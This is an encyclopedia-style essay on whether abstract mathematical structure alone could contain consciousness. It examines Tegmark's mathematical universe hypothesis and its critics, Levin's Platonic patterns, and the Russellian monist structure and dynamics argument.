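# Whether abstract structure is enough for consciousness, or something must "breathe fire" into it

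## Hawking's question and what it asks about minds

Whether abstract structure is enough for consciousness is a question in metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. Consciousness here means experience. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Suppose someone wrote out a complete mathematical description of a person with a headache, including every particle and how it changes. The description would specify a mathematical object, which some philosophers think exists whether or not anything physical matches it. Does that object, taken alone, include a headache? The intuitive answer is no, but it is harder to say what the object lacks. It might lack physical existence, some inner nature beneath the equations, or a process that actually runs. Several writers describe the missing ingredient with a phrase from the physicist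 Stephen Hawking, who asked what "breathes fire into the equations".

### The question in its setting

Hawking's question comes near the end of *A Brief History of Time* (1988), his popular book on cosmology, on page 174 of the New York edition according to MacTutor's *Quotations*. He has just described the search for a unified theory, which would combine gravity with quantum mechanics and cover every force, and he takes up Einstein's question of how much choice God had in constructing the universe. Hawking had proposed that space and time form a finite whole without an edge, like the surface of the Earth but with more dimensions. If so, there were no starting conditions to choose. That would leave only the laws to choose, and perhaps only one unified theory, or a handful, is both self-consistent and able to allow structures as complicated as human beings.

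Hawking then writes that even a unique theory would be "just a set of rules and equations", and he asks what "breathes fire into the equations and makes a universe for them to describe". Scientists normally construct mathematical models, but no model explains why there should be a universe for it to fit. Hawking wonders whether the theory could be so compelling that it brings about its own existence, or whether it needs a creator, and if so, who created him. He leaves these questions for everyone to discuss once physicists have the theory.

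Hawking's fire is whatever separates an existing universe from a merely possible one. A universe containing only cold gas would need it as much as ours does, so his question is not about consciousness.

The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, in *On the Intrinsic Nature of the Physical* (1999), put the passage at the head of his chapter and said he was "co-opting the sentiment for another purpose". He argued that even a complete and adequate physics would leave out some general facts about the stuff of the world, and that the missing facts are of the kind that could help explain experience. Hawking asks why there is anything for the equations to be true of, whereas Rosenberg assumes there is something and asks what it is like in itself.

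Later writers have extended the phrase further, not always as candidly as Rosenberg. Galen Strawson, in *Consciousness Is Matter* (2016), credits Hawking with dramatically stating that physicists learn nothing about the intrinsic nature of matter, which is a generous reading of a passage about why the universe exists. For the physicist Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, the fire is the essence of the "stuff" that stands in relations, and it makes an observer's structure sentient. *The sounds of science*, a collection of short pieces on open problems by 't Hooft, Phillips and colleagues (2024), includes one by Suzy Lidström and Solange Cantanhede titled "What breathes the fire of consciousness into our brains?" Their subject is how consciousness emerges in individuals, which is closer to biology than to anything in Hawking or Rosenberg. A short blog post, Qualia Computing's *The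 fire that breathes reality into the equations of physics*, quotes Hawking's paragraph and answers in one line that the fire is consciousness itself. On that reading, consciousness makes the universe real, so a mind does not need a universe that is already real.

### Structure, and what can have it

A structure is a set of elements together with the relations among them, whatever the elements are. In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) illustrates the idea with the two-element group, shown below in three notations.

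| Addition | Multiplication | Even and odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | odd and odd make even |

Addition here is modulo two, as on a clock with only two hours, so 1 + 1 = 0. The last column shows the results of adding even and odd whole numbers.

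If we pair 0 with e and with even, and 1 with a and with odd, every line in one column turns into the line beside it. A pairing that keeps all the relations in this way is an isomorphism, so the three systems are isomorphic. In symbols, an isomorphism from the first column to the second is a one-to-one pairing *f* such that *f*(x + y) = *f*(x) × *f*(y) for every x and y. Pairing 0 with a and 1 with e fails, because it turns 0 + 0 = 0 into a × a = a, which is false, since a × a = e. The structure therefore distinguishes its two elements, because one of them leaves unchanged whatever it combines with and the other does not. It contains no other information about them, not even whether they are numbers or letters. Tegmark can encode the whole structure as a string of eleven digits, 11220000110. He also counts isomorphic structures as the same structure, and his answer to Hawking depends on this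 step.

The numbers 0 and 1 are abstract. On the usual view they have no place and no date, and they cause nothing. A light switch is concrete: it is on a wall, somebody fitted it in a certain year, and it turns on the lamp. Yet the switch can have the same structure as the numbers. Let e be leaving it alone and let a be flipping it. Two flips put it back where it was, so a × a = e, and the other three lines hold as well. When a concrete thing has a structure, it instantiates that structure. (Even and odd have this one too, but they are abstract themselves, so they do not count as an instantiation in the sense at issue here.)

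Philosophers disagree about whether a structure could exist without being instantiated. Hamlin (2025), in *The universal theory of structure*, defends the view that it could, which philosophers of mathematics call *ante rem* ("before the thing") structuralism. On the rival *in re* view, structures depend for their existence on the things that have them. If that view is right, there are no uninstantiated structures, so we need not ask whether one could contain a mind.

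An intrinsic nature is what a thing is in itself, apart from its relations to other things and its effects on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* contrasts a ball's round shape, which belongs to the ball alone, with its tendency to roll when someone pushes it. But the round shape seems to consist in spatial relations among the ball's parts, so the entry separates relatively intrinsic properties, which rest on such relations, from absolutely intrinsic ones, which do not. The argument about consciousness depends on the absolutely intrinsic kind. Mass is a doubtful candidate because, as David Chalmers has put it, all that a physicist specifies about mass comes down to how a thing tends to accelerate under forces. Bertrand Russell had already remarked that "physics is silent" on what lies beneath such behaviour.

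### Three questions in one phrase

Rosenberg's chapter uses a toy world that helps to separate ideas the talk of fire combines. Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by rule. Each cell has eight neighbours and is either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Conway proved that a grid with these rules can work as a universal Turing machine, in effect a general-purpose computer, and that it can hold patterns that copy themselves. Rosenberg therefore imagines a grid large enough for patterns that behave like thinking creatures, which respond to their surroundings and seem to act with purpose.

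In the game of Life, the "on" property is the one that is not "off" and that has a certain role in the rules, and the "off" property is the one that is not "on". Rosenberg calls this a bare difference because no further fact about the two properties underlies it. Anyone who actually plays Life uses things that have a nature beyond the game, which Rosenberg calls carriers. Carriers can be red and black checkers that people move by the rules, or voltages in a computer. With checkers, the difference between red and black stands in for the difference between on and off.

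The creatures' world could take at least three forms. In the unrun world, nobody ever plays the game, but the rules and the starting grid still fix every later state, much as arithmetic fixes digits of π that nobody will ever calculate. In the computer world, a machine steps through the states as voltages. In the pure world, the grid exists in its own right, as our universe does, but nothing underlies the on and off states, and the rules describe them completely. The game has exactly the same structure in all three.

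Hawking's question, what makes a structure real and not merely possible, applies to the unrun world and the pure world. Their structures match completely, so if one is real and the other is not, the difference lies outside structure. That is awkward for anyone who thinks physical reality is entirely structure. Hamlin recounts that the philosopher Steven French named this difficulty the "collapse problem". Without intrinsic natures, it becomes hard to see what separates the physical world from a mathematical one. Hamlin accepts the collapse. On his view, the word "physical" works rather like "here", in that a structure is physical from the standpoint of an observer inside it, and there is no further fact about which structures are physical. He notes that James Ladyman and Don Ross decline to say what distinguishes physical structure from mathematical structure.

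Rosenberg asks instead whether a real structure must have an intrinsic nature to contain experience. His test case is the pure world, and he sides with a sceptic who doubts that any pattern of on and off could support experience, however purposefully the creatures in it behaved. The sceptic points out that red differs from green because of what red and green are like, so the difference between them is not bare. Rosenberg also holds, separately, that a pure world is impossible, because every other pattern of this sort that we know of needs carriers. But in a chapter of a later book, *The Argument against Physicalism* (2004), he grants that his arguments do not rule out a purely relational world, so his theory has to take the need for carriers as an axiom, supported only by intuition.

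Another question is whether there can be a mind only if someone or something physically carries out a computation. A physical system implements a computation when its states change as the computation requires. The computer in the computer world does this, and the unrun grid does not. Chalmers thinks that the difference matters. *Information, computation, and reality* (2022), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, summarises his view. Computation has to happen in a causal system, and the structures in physics must also have a causal side, with facts about what would have happened had things been otherwise. He concludes that pure mathematics is not enough. The blogger doubts this because causation is arguably a relation itself, and mathematical structures have relations. That doubt is fair up to a point, but a relation labelled "causes" in a mathematical structure may not be a cause, just as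 the letter a in the table is not a flip of a switch.

Someone's answer to one of these questions need not settle her answers to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of dualist who believes that intrinsic natures underlie everything in physics, but that consciousness is a separate basic ingredient to which those natures contribute nothing. She might add that these natures are what the unrun world lacks. A structural realist could say that the pure world is fully real and its creatures conscious, with no intrinsic natures anywhere. A functionalist could insist that the creatures have minds only if something physical runs them, and have no opinion about what a voltage is in itself.

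Stoica argues that a system could be real, running and identical in structure to a conscious person, down to the particle, and still have no experience. On his account, a single quantum state is compatible with infinitely many ways of matching its mathematics to physical properties such as position. Under most of these matchings, a pattern with the same structure as an observer holds records that don't match its surroundings. Since people plainly know things about their surroundings, Stoica infers that only a vanishingly small fraction of these patterns are sentient, and that something other than structure determines which ones are. The inference works only if each matching counts as giving a further candidate observer, which a structuralist may well reject.

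### Five positions

Five answers to these questions have serious defenders.

- According to the mathematical universe hypothesis, which is Tegmark's, physical reality does not merely fit a mathematical structure but is one, so a structure rich enough to contain observers needs nothing added.
- Russellian monists hold that physics gives only structure, and that the intrinsic natures beneath it at least partly constitute consciousness.
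- Ontic structural realists hold that structure is the basic furniture of the physical world, with no hidden natures beneath it, and those who apply this to the mind conclude that experience is structural too.
- Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, or on the computational version whatever carries out the right computation, and those who demand implementation add that something physical has to do it.
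- Others hold that even the right organisation, physically running, is not enough, because consciousness also depends on the physical constitution of the system that has it.

These views do not all exclude one another. A Russellian monist can agree that a mind needs a running process and add that the process also needs the right intrinsic natures underneath it. The plainest conflict is between Tegmark's hypothesis and the demand for something physical. Even that conflict is weaker if Hamlin is right about the word "physical", because a creature in the unrun world could then correctly call its own computations physical.

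## The view that a mathematical structure needs nothing added

Hawking asked what breathes fire into the equations, and Tegmark answers that nothing has to. He argues that the mathematical universe hypothesis is less radical than it sounds, because anyone who believes in a world independent of human beings has already accepted its premise.

### From an independent world to a mathematical one

The argument that Tegmark published in 2007 has five steps.

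1. A physical reality exists that is completely independent of human beings.
2. A complete description of that reality would therefore have to make sense to aliens or future supercomputers, so it could not use concepts that only humans share.
3. A description without such concepts can mention only abstract entities and the relations between them, and abstract entities with relations between them are a mathematical structure.
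4. Isomorphic structures are one and the same structure.
5. The physical world is isomorphic to the structure in its complete description, so it is that structure.

Few physicists would dispute that reality exists independently of humans, though Tegmark notes that solipsists do, and that some adherents of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics may, because they hold that there is no reality without observation. The argument then turns to human concepts, which he calls baggage. A theory in physics normally has equations and some baggage, which connects the equations to what people can observe. Medicine is nearly all baggage. So is the Norse account of a giant tree, Yggdrasil, whose trunk supports the Earth, because it leaves "tree" and "Earth" undefined. Describing a tree as an arrangement of atoms, and the atoms as a state of a quantum field, would reduce the baggage, and Tegmark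 expects a final theory to have none.

Tegmark uses the sentence "God created Adam and Eve" to illustrate what would remain once the baggage is removed. The sentence becomes a set of three elements and one relation, which holds only from the first element to the second and from the first to the third, with no mention of a deity or of creating. He uses the example to show that an English sentence about related things is not yet a mathematical structure, but it also shows how much is removed. A baggage-free description will leave out any feature of the world that is not a matter of relations, and nothing in the first three steps rules such features out. Tegmark's separate reason for ruling them out is that properties beyond the structure would have no observable effects. He invokes Karl Popper, the philosopher who made testability the mark of science, against believing in them.

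The argument also assumes that reality has a complete description. A world could exist independently of us without anyone, human or alien, being able to describe it completely. *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark 2005) debates this and other questions among three physicists who agree about the formalism of physics but disagree about what it means. Alford doubts that physics is converging on final laws and that aliens would share our mathematics. He imagines "pragmatic aliens" who checked millions of cases of Fermat's last theorem and declared it proved. Tegmark replies that aliens with unfamiliar mathematics would only be exploring a different part of one consistent picture.

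In *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009), the physicist Gil Jannes thinks we needn't wait for aliens to test whether mathematics depends on humans, because plenty of intelligent non-humans live on Earth. He points out that trained chimpanzees can add digits, but that no animal we know of gets far beyond counting, and concludes that mathematics is at least partly a human construction. This is thin evidence, because chimpanzees could be unable to do calculus whether or not calculus depends on people.

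### Experience in an object where nothing happens

Tegmark's reply to Hawking's question is that there is "no breathing required", because a mathematical structure is a universe rather than a description of one. He says any observers in it will find themselves in a world that seems physically real to them, as ours does to us.

That reply depends heavily on a claim about minds. In his first paper on the subject, *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), Tegmark used the claim to define physical existence. By his definition, a structure exists physically if every self-aware substructure in it (a part that is conscious of itself, as a person is) perceives itself as living in a physically real world. A universe of cold gas meets this condition automatically, because it contains no observers who could violate it. More importantly, the definition assumes that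 observers in a structure perceive something, which a sceptic about abstract headaches denies.

Tegmark's 2007 argument gives another reason to think that a mathematical structure can contain experience. If our universe is a structure, then at least one structure contains experience, because our universe does. Tegmark can therefore say that some mathematics is conscious without first explaining how it could be. But the argument depends entirely on the universe being identical to the structure.

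A mathematical structure never changes, but experience seems to consist of one thing after another. Tegmark tries to make this less strange by treating the structure as all of history rather than a single moment, and by distinguishing an outside view of it from an inside view. A mathematician studying the structure has the outside view, like a bird surveying a landscape, and an observer living in it has the inside view, like a frog.

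His example is a world of point particles that move under Newton's gravity. In four dimensions, three of space and one of time, each particle's history is a line. A particle moving at constant velocity looks like a straight strand of uncooked spaghetti, and two particles orbiting each other look like strands wound into a double helix. The bird sees only these shapes, which the frog sees as motion and forces. The frog itself is a thick bundle of strands, whose intertwining corresponds to particles storing and processing information about their surroundings. Tegmark holds that this processing gives rise to the sensation of self-awareness at each point along the bundle, and that the frog experiences the resulting series of perceptions as the passage of time.

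The link between the processing and the sensation is a separate hypothesis. In the debate with Hut and Alford, Tegmark says he believes consciousness is "the way information feels when being processed". Since matter can process information in many ways, he expects many levels and kinds of consciousness. He admits that this is unproven and says nobody could prove it, since he cannot even prove to his colleagues that he is self-aware.

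"When being processed" suggests that something happens, but nothing happens in the bird's view, so Tegmark has to treat processing as a pattern of relations between earlier and later parts of the bundle. Many people who take relativity seriously already accept something similar. They think of past, present and future as equally real, and still think their brains process information. Tegmark goes further than most of them and infers that a simulated universe would not need to run.

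Deriving the inside view from the outside view is hard even in ordinary physics. Tegmark imagines a genie giving the dying Newton the equations of general relativity, and asks whether Newton would have recognised them as a theory of gravity. A theory without baggage doesn't include a translation of its equations into observations, so one would have to work out from the mathematics alone what its inhabitants observe. He suggests starting with symmetries, the rearrangements of a structure's elements that leave every relation intact, because no inhabitant could detect a difference between elements that a symmetry can swap.

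For physics, Tegmark needs to recover only what he calls the consensus view. The world looks different to a cat, a bee that sees polarised light and a bat that uses sonar, but they all agree on whether the door is open. He concludes that physicists can get by without a detailed understanding of consciousness, which seems fair. The question about minds, though, concerns the ways the animals' views differ. Tegmark has said that the structure contains these differences, but he has not shown how to find them there.

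### Every structure, or every computable one

If our universe is a mathematical structure, the question is whether the endlessly many other structures are universes too. In 1998 Tegmark set out three options: all structures exist physically, some do, or none do. Experience rules out the last. He thought most physicists with a mathematical view of the world believed that only some do, and he found this view arbitrary. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Why should a structure with that ratio exist physically when one with a ratio of 1,996 does not? Why should one with three dimensions of space and one of time exist, and not one with seventeen and five? The physicist John Wheeler had asked the same thing about the equations themselves. If every structure exists physically, there is no selection to explain.

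By 2007 Tegmark regarded this as a consequence of the hypothesis rather than an option. He held that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same, so whatever exists mathematically also exists physically. But one could also use this identity to rule out mathematical entities that don't exist physically. Chen (2024), in *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism*, mentions a position on which the mathematical entities that match physical ones are physical, and the rest do not exist. Someone who holds this position could accept all five steps of Tegmark's argument, and so agree that our universe is a structure, but deny that a mathematical description of a person with a headache includes a headache when nothing physical matches it. To conclude that every structure exists physically, Tegmark also needs uninstantiated structures to exist, as *ante rem* structuralists say they can. He believes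 they do, and calls his view a form of radical Platonism, but the five steps do not establish that they do.

Critics objected that if everything exists, anything is possible. In a theological version of the objection, some universe must contain an omnipotent God, who could then insert himself into all the others. Tegmark answers that many things people can imagine are not mathematical structures, because no one can specify all their relations without contradiction.

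Tegmark had called himself both a formalist, for whom mathematics is the study of strings of symbols manipulated by rules, and a Platonist, for whom it concerns objects that are "out there". Alford objected that Gödel's theorem separates the two views, because in any sufficiently powerful system the rules fail to prove some of the truths. Tegmark found the objection interesting and responded by shrinking his multiverse. In the 2005 debate he suggested that only fully decidable structures, in which the rules settle every statement, exist physically. Two years later he proposed the computable universe hypothesis, which says that a program guaranteed to stop could work out every relation in our universe's structure.

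Tegmark suspects that relations which no halting program can settle are not properly defined, in which case a universe could not be made of them. Whether a number *n* is prime can be settled, because a program can check it and then halt. Whether there is a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two) somewhere above *n* may not be. A program can search upwards and halt when it finds a pair, but if there is none it will search forever. When Tegmark wrote, nobody knew of a program certain to halt for every *n*.

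The restriction to computable structures avoids familiar paradoxes about sets that contain themselves. Each computable structure has a finite description, so one can list them all, and the whole collection is not itself a computable structure, so it is not a member of itself. However, Tegmark acknowledges that virtually every successful theory in the history of physics violates the restriction. Those theories use real numbers, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits, so a program cannot take one as input. One response is to use only algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Programs can handle these exactly, but the functions one can build from them are not enough to solve the differential equations of classical physics. The other response is to treat continuous quantities as approximations to something discrete, much as a smooth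 fluid turns out to consist of atoms.

Excluding some structures also creates a philosophical problem. Tegmark had rejected the view that only some structures exist physically because it left the choice unexplained, and now he seems to make such a choice himself. He guesses that the excluded structures were never well defined, so that he is leaving nothing out. That commits him to something like constructivism, the school in mathematics that accepts only what one can build step by step, and many mathematicians who are content with the real numbers will not agree.

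His recent work leans the same way. Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, catalogues 88 structures and specifies the infinite ones with tiny programs in a language that has nine commands. He notes that finite programs cannot pick out every real number, and that some mathematicians doubt whether real numbers exist in the way whole numbers do. He is restrained about the hypothesis itself, writing that one may consider a physical system as described by a structure or "optionally" as being one.

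### A chair, a transcription and a pendulum

Piet Hut, the third participant in the 2005 debate, suspects a category mistake, the error of treating something as a kind of thing it is not. He distinguishes a particular chair, which exists, from a chair in general. Hut says triangles always belong with the chair in general, and he has never come across one that exists individually as a chair does. Tegmark answers that the entire universe is a single mathematical structure and that every particular object is somewhere inside it.

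The chair is particular largely because of where and when it is, and place and date are relations to other things. A structure taken as a whole has no place or date, but neither does the universe. Similarly, two isomorphic light switches on two walls are still two switches because, although they share a structure, their relations to everything else differ. Chen makes a similar point that a model of part of a world often fits several distinct systems equally well. Only a whole world has no further relations, because nothing is outside it.

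Hut is right about chairs, and Tegmark can agree with him. They disagree about whether there could be two universes exactly alike. On Tegmark's view there could not, because anyone who supposes there are two has only described one universe twice. Readers who find two such universes conceivable will think that he fails to account for particular things when he moves from chairs to whole universes.

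Alford objects to Tegmark's phrase "self-aware substructure". We learn nothing by replacing "it is dark in here" with a statement about the low intensity of electromagnetic radiation, and he thinks that redescribing conscious beings as self-aware substructures is a "similarly empty transcription". Tegmark answers that all human language is loose, which is why he prefers mathematics for describing a reality independent of us. Alford has the stronger case on this point, because "self-aware" is human language too, and therefore baggage by Tegmark's own standard. Tegmark gives no condition, stated purely in terms of relations, that a substructure must meet to count as self-aware. The closest he comes is information processing, and he grants that its connection with feeling is a hypothesis.

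Jannes offers a case in which, he thinks, the mathematics fails to fix the physics. A weight on an ideal spring is a harmonic oscillator, which takes as long over a small swing as over a large one. A pendulum is anharmonic, because its wide swings take longer. In classical mechanics one may change the variables that describe a system, provided that the equations of motion keep their general form. With a suitable pair of variables, *Q* and *P*, both systems obey the same two equations:

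*H* = *P*

*Q* = *t* + *Q*₀

Here *H* is the energy, *t* is time and *Q*₀ is the initial value of *Q*. *P* stays constant while *Q* grows steadily. Jannes concludes that a single mathematical description covers two very different physical objects, and that only the choice of physical coordinates distinguishes them.

In 2007 Tegmark had already warned that small differences of definition make different structures, which suggests a reply to Jannes. For example, the real numbers considered only as a continuous line are a different structure from the same numbers with a distance defined between each pair. By that standard, Jannes's description is incomplete. The spring and the pendulum both repeat their motion, so a full description must include how far *Q* runs before the system is back where it began. This distance is the same at every energy for the spring but not for the pendulum, so the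 two structures differ mathematically. Jannes notes that for oscillators in two or more dimensions one cannot in general find variables that hide the difference.

The example shows how easily a correct set of equations can be mistaken for a complete description, but not that a complete description would leave the physics undetermined.

### Isomorphic to a structure, or identical with it

In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes affectionately about Tegmark's *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) but is not persuaded by its thesis. He accepts that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure with simple and elegant laws, and he treats this belief as a starting point for studying science. Tegmark goes further, claiming that the world is the structure and that every other structure exists in the same sense.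 Aaronson calls this further claim basically devoid of content.

Aaronson also objects to Tegmark's use of evidence. Tegmark counts the success of mathematics in physics as support for his view and predicts that physicists will find more mathematical regularities. But mathematics can describe anything that can be described at all, if only with a gigantic string of digits that lists everything that ever happens. The surprising fact is that the laws are elegant, and Aaronson thinks Tegmark could explain the laws whether they turned out elegant or messy, by saying either that the universe is mathematical or that ours is a random pick from all the structures that allow life. Jannes adds that the same differential equations are used to model economies and populations, which hardly anyone thinks are made of mathematics.

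Tegmark had rejected this distinction in 2007, writing that if two structures are isomorphic, there is no meaningful sense in which they are not one and the same. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (2024) quotes a later version of his argument, in which he says that if one can pair every entity in physical reality with one in a mathematical structure, such as a field strength with a number, then physical reality "meets the definition of being a mathematical structure". The paper objects that somebody would have to do the pairing. This objection fails because a pairing can exist without anyone carrying it out.

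An isomorphism compares only the relations within two things, which is why the light switch could match the numbers 0 and 1 even though the switch is also attached to a wall. An isomorphism between the universe and a mathematical structure would therefore show only that the universe *has* that structure. To conclude that the universe *is* the structure, we also need the premise that it has nothing else, which Tegmark set out to prove.

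Mathematics alone does not seem to supply the missing premise. Many philosophers of mathematics hold that isomorphic structures are identical, but in *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (2024), Chen treats extending this principle to physical structures as a further step, which the trend of modern physics motivates but the mathematics does not imply. Even within mathematics the principle is optional. In standard set theory, the set containing only the empty set, {∅}, differs from the set containing only {∅}, although each has exactly one member and they match as bare structures. Mathematicians usually do not care which objects fill the places in a pattern, but *The Hole Argument and Beyond, Part I* (2023), which concerns models of spacetime, argues that this indifference leaves them flexible about identity and does not oblige them to use isomorphism as the standard. *On Conway's Numbers and Games,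 the Von Neumann Universe* (2025) compares Tegmark's practice to a telephone book in which isomorphic structures share a number, and calls his answer unsatisfactory.

Tegmark has also changed his standard for when two definitions give the same structure. In 2007 he counted them as the same if the relations in each would generate those in the other. In 2026 he chose isomorphism alone, because the earlier, broader rule counts as one structure some things that mathematicians tell apart, including two groups with 260 elements each. The choice hardly matters in a catalogue, but if structures are universes, there ought to be a fact about how many there are that doesn't depend on which definition an author chooses.

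Chen explains how someone could accept that isomorphic structures are identical and still distinguish the physical from the mathematical. Mathematicians define isomorphism only between things of the same type, so they can ask whether two metric spaces are isomorphic, but not whether a metric space is isomorphic to a topological space. If physical and mathematical things belong to different types, no isomorphism between them is defined. Tegmark would no doubt ask what makes the types different, and Chen concedes that a structuralist would want the answer to be structural. One of her candidates is causal structure, but that brings back the earlier doubt about whether causation is just another relation.

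Chen also suggests marking what is actual. In a toy world consisting of a single field, the mathematics covers every possible arrangement of the field, and one can add a label to the arrangement that is actual. But for each arrangement, there is a mathematical structure in which that arrangement has the label. A label inside the mathematics therefore cannot pick out the actual arrangement unless something outside the mathematics already has.

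Tegmark's argument from isomorphism is therefore good only against people who agree that every genuine difference is structural. He can tell others that non-structural properties would have no observable effects, but some of them will reply that they know one such property first-hand, by having experiences.

### Levin's patterns

Michael Levin's recent paper *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* shares Tegmark's Platonism and almost nothing else. Levin runs a laboratory that combines developmental biology, computer science and cognitive science. He argues that some facts, such as the value of *e*, would stay the same even if the constants of physics changed, and he places them in a non-physical space that mathematicians explore rather than invent. He then supposes that this space also holds active patterns, which pursue goals with varying competence, and that some of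 these patterns are minds. The patterns enter, or "ingress" into, bodies. On this account, parents and engineers build interfaces that let a pattern through, rather than making consciousness themselves. The interfaces may be biological, robotic or a mixture.

In Tegmark's view there is only one realm, and a person's body is already part of the mathematical structure, so nothing has to enter the body from another realm. His structures are immutable and do not act on a physical world, since no separate physical world exists. Levin proposes two realms that interact. He openly calls this dualism and acknowledges that dualism is out of favour.

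The standard objection to dualism is that a non-physical thing could not affect a physical one. Levin replies that mathematics has always done so. For example, seven tiles will not form a rectangle with more than one row because seven is prime. Primality exerts no force on the tiles, so to call it a cause, Levin adopts two loose definitions of causation. On the first, a cause is whatever most insightfully explains why one thing happened and not another, and primality may well qualify. On the second, a cause is something that would have changed the effect if it had been changed, but it is hard to say what changing the primality of seven would mean. In any case, a fixed fact that limits what tiles can do is very different from a mind that wants something.

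Levin's evidence is that newly engineered organisms, which have no evolutionary history to explain their form and behaviour, show goals and abilities that nobody designed, and that even simple sorting algorithms have unexpected abilities. These findings give biologists a reason to look for further causes, but they do not show that those causes are non-physical. Levin says that his laboratory mostly studies observable behaviour and that he makes no strong claims about consciousness.

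Levin also doesn't answer Hawking's question, since he takes the physical world as given. He describes consciousness as "the view from the Platonic space into the physical world". If that is right, a pattern would have nothing to view without a physical world, so Levin's account of minds would require a physical world in addition to abstract structure, unlike Tegmark's.

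## The view that experience is what structure leaves out

Some of Tegmark's critics reply that they know one non-structural property first-hand, by having experiences. Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington said something similar in the 1920s. Later philosophers developed the idea into an argument that no structural description implies that anyone is conscious, and a theory of what physical things are in themselves.

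### Equations and pointer readings

Russell wrote in 1959, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that physics gives us only "certain equations giving abstract properties" of how events change, and does not describe what changes. The same equation covers a weight bobbing on a spring and electric charge surging back and forth in a circuit. A physicist can tell us that charge is what moves in the circuit, but an account of charge, like one of mass, is an account of how things behave.

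In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell wrote that percepts, the things we are aware of when we perceive, are the only part of the physical world that we know "otherwise than abstractly". Alter and Nagasawa explain in *What is Russellian Monism?* (2012) that if physicists describe how things are related but not what they are, and experience acquaints us with what something is, then experience may be a sample of what physicists leave out. Russell himself thought the basic stuff of the world was neither mental nor physical, and scholars still argue about how far his structuralism went. Elkind and Shipley contend that later philosophers have wrongly taken him for an epistemic structural realist, roughly someone who holds that structure is all we can know of the physical world.

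In his 1928 book, Eddington contrasted Victorian physicists, who thought of atoms as tiny billiard balls, with modern ones, who know an atom only as a set of pointer readings. He said that for his own brain he had an insight that did not come from the readings, and that it revealed a background of consciousness behind them. He expected the background of other readings to be continuous with this one, though not always to have the "more specialized attributes" of consciousness. He was generalising to all matter from a single case, which is weak evidence, although nobody has a second case to compare it with.

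### The structure and dynamics argument

It doesn't follow from any of this that experience *must* be something physicists leave out. For that we need an argument, and Chalmers, in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), supplied the best-known one. Torin Alter later set it out in steps, which Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, reproduces before attacking it. In substance:

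1. Every physical truth is purely structural.
2. The only truths one can deduce from purely structural truths are purely structural too.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not purely structural.
4. So there are truths about consciousness that nobody could deduce from the complete physical truth.

"Deduce" here means work out by reasoning alone, without further observation. "Dynamics" in the argument's name refers to how structure changes over time.

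Chalmers meant the argument to explain why three older puzzles seem to trouble physicalists, who hold that everything is physical. The first is about Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She learns every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room, yet still seems to learn something when she first sees red. The second is that zombies, which would be physically identical to us but have no experience, seem conceivable. The third is the explanatory gap. Even if neuroscientists matched every feeling with a brain state, we could still ask why that state feels like anything. If the argument is sound, all three puzzles arise because structural premises yield only structural conclusions.

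Everything depends on what "structural" means. In 2010 Chalmers defined a structural truth as one that is equivalent to a certain kind of Ramsey sentence, so called after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To make a Ramsey sentence from a theory, we replace each theoretical term with a variable and claim only that something or other fills its place. For two isolated bodies, Newton's theory of gravity gives:

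There is a quantity *X* such that, as a matter of law, *a*₁ = *GX*₂/*r*² and *a*₂ = *GX*₁/*r*²

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rates at which the bodies accelerate towards each other, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The word "mass" has disappeared. The sentence tells us that the bodies have some quantity which behaves in this way, and nothing more about what the quantity is. Chalmers allows a structural truth to keep only the vocabulary of space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. (If we removed the words for space, time and law as well, almost any collection with enough members would make the sentence true, as Max Newman objected to Russell in 1928.)

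The second premise needs a small correction. "The ball is round" implies "the ball is round or somebody has a headache", which mentions a headache and so is arguably not purely structural. Nobody thinks that such deductions explain consciousness, and Chalmers needs only the narrower claim that no structural truth implies that someone actually has an experience.

### Three ways to read "structural"

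Daniel Stoljar has questioned the word "structure" most closely. In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* (2015), he distinguishes three versions of the argument and rejects them all. He suspects that today's physics is incomplete and that a better physics, different in kind, might account for consciousness, a view he names after the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The argument, if sound, threatens this view because a future physics that was just as structural as ours would leave the same gap.

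Stoljar argues that every premise fails if a structural truth is simply a truth about relations. Physicists can describe properties that are not relations. We can deduce the shape of a region from the distances between the points that form it, and a shape is not a relation between that region and anything else. "This pain is worse than that one" is a truth about both consciousness and a relation. Alter replies that truths about consciousness are not *solely* about relations, since the comparison is also about pain. Stoljar answers that "the Earth is heavier than the Moon" isn't solely about a relation either, because it is also about the physical world. If we read one premise more strictly, we have to read the others the same way.

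The philosopher Derk Pereboom offers a better reading, using the earlier distinction between relatively and absolutely intrinsic properties. Only absolutely intrinsic properties fall outside structure, so a ball's roundness counts as structural. This handles the shape example, but the argument now depends more on the third premise, which must mean that some experiences involve absolutely intrinsic properties. Stoljar asks how anyone knows that. If I feel as if I am touching velvet, perhaps that feeling is absolutely intrinsic, or perhaps it is like the shape of my brain, which is mine alone but may still consist in how its parts are related. He regards the question as open.

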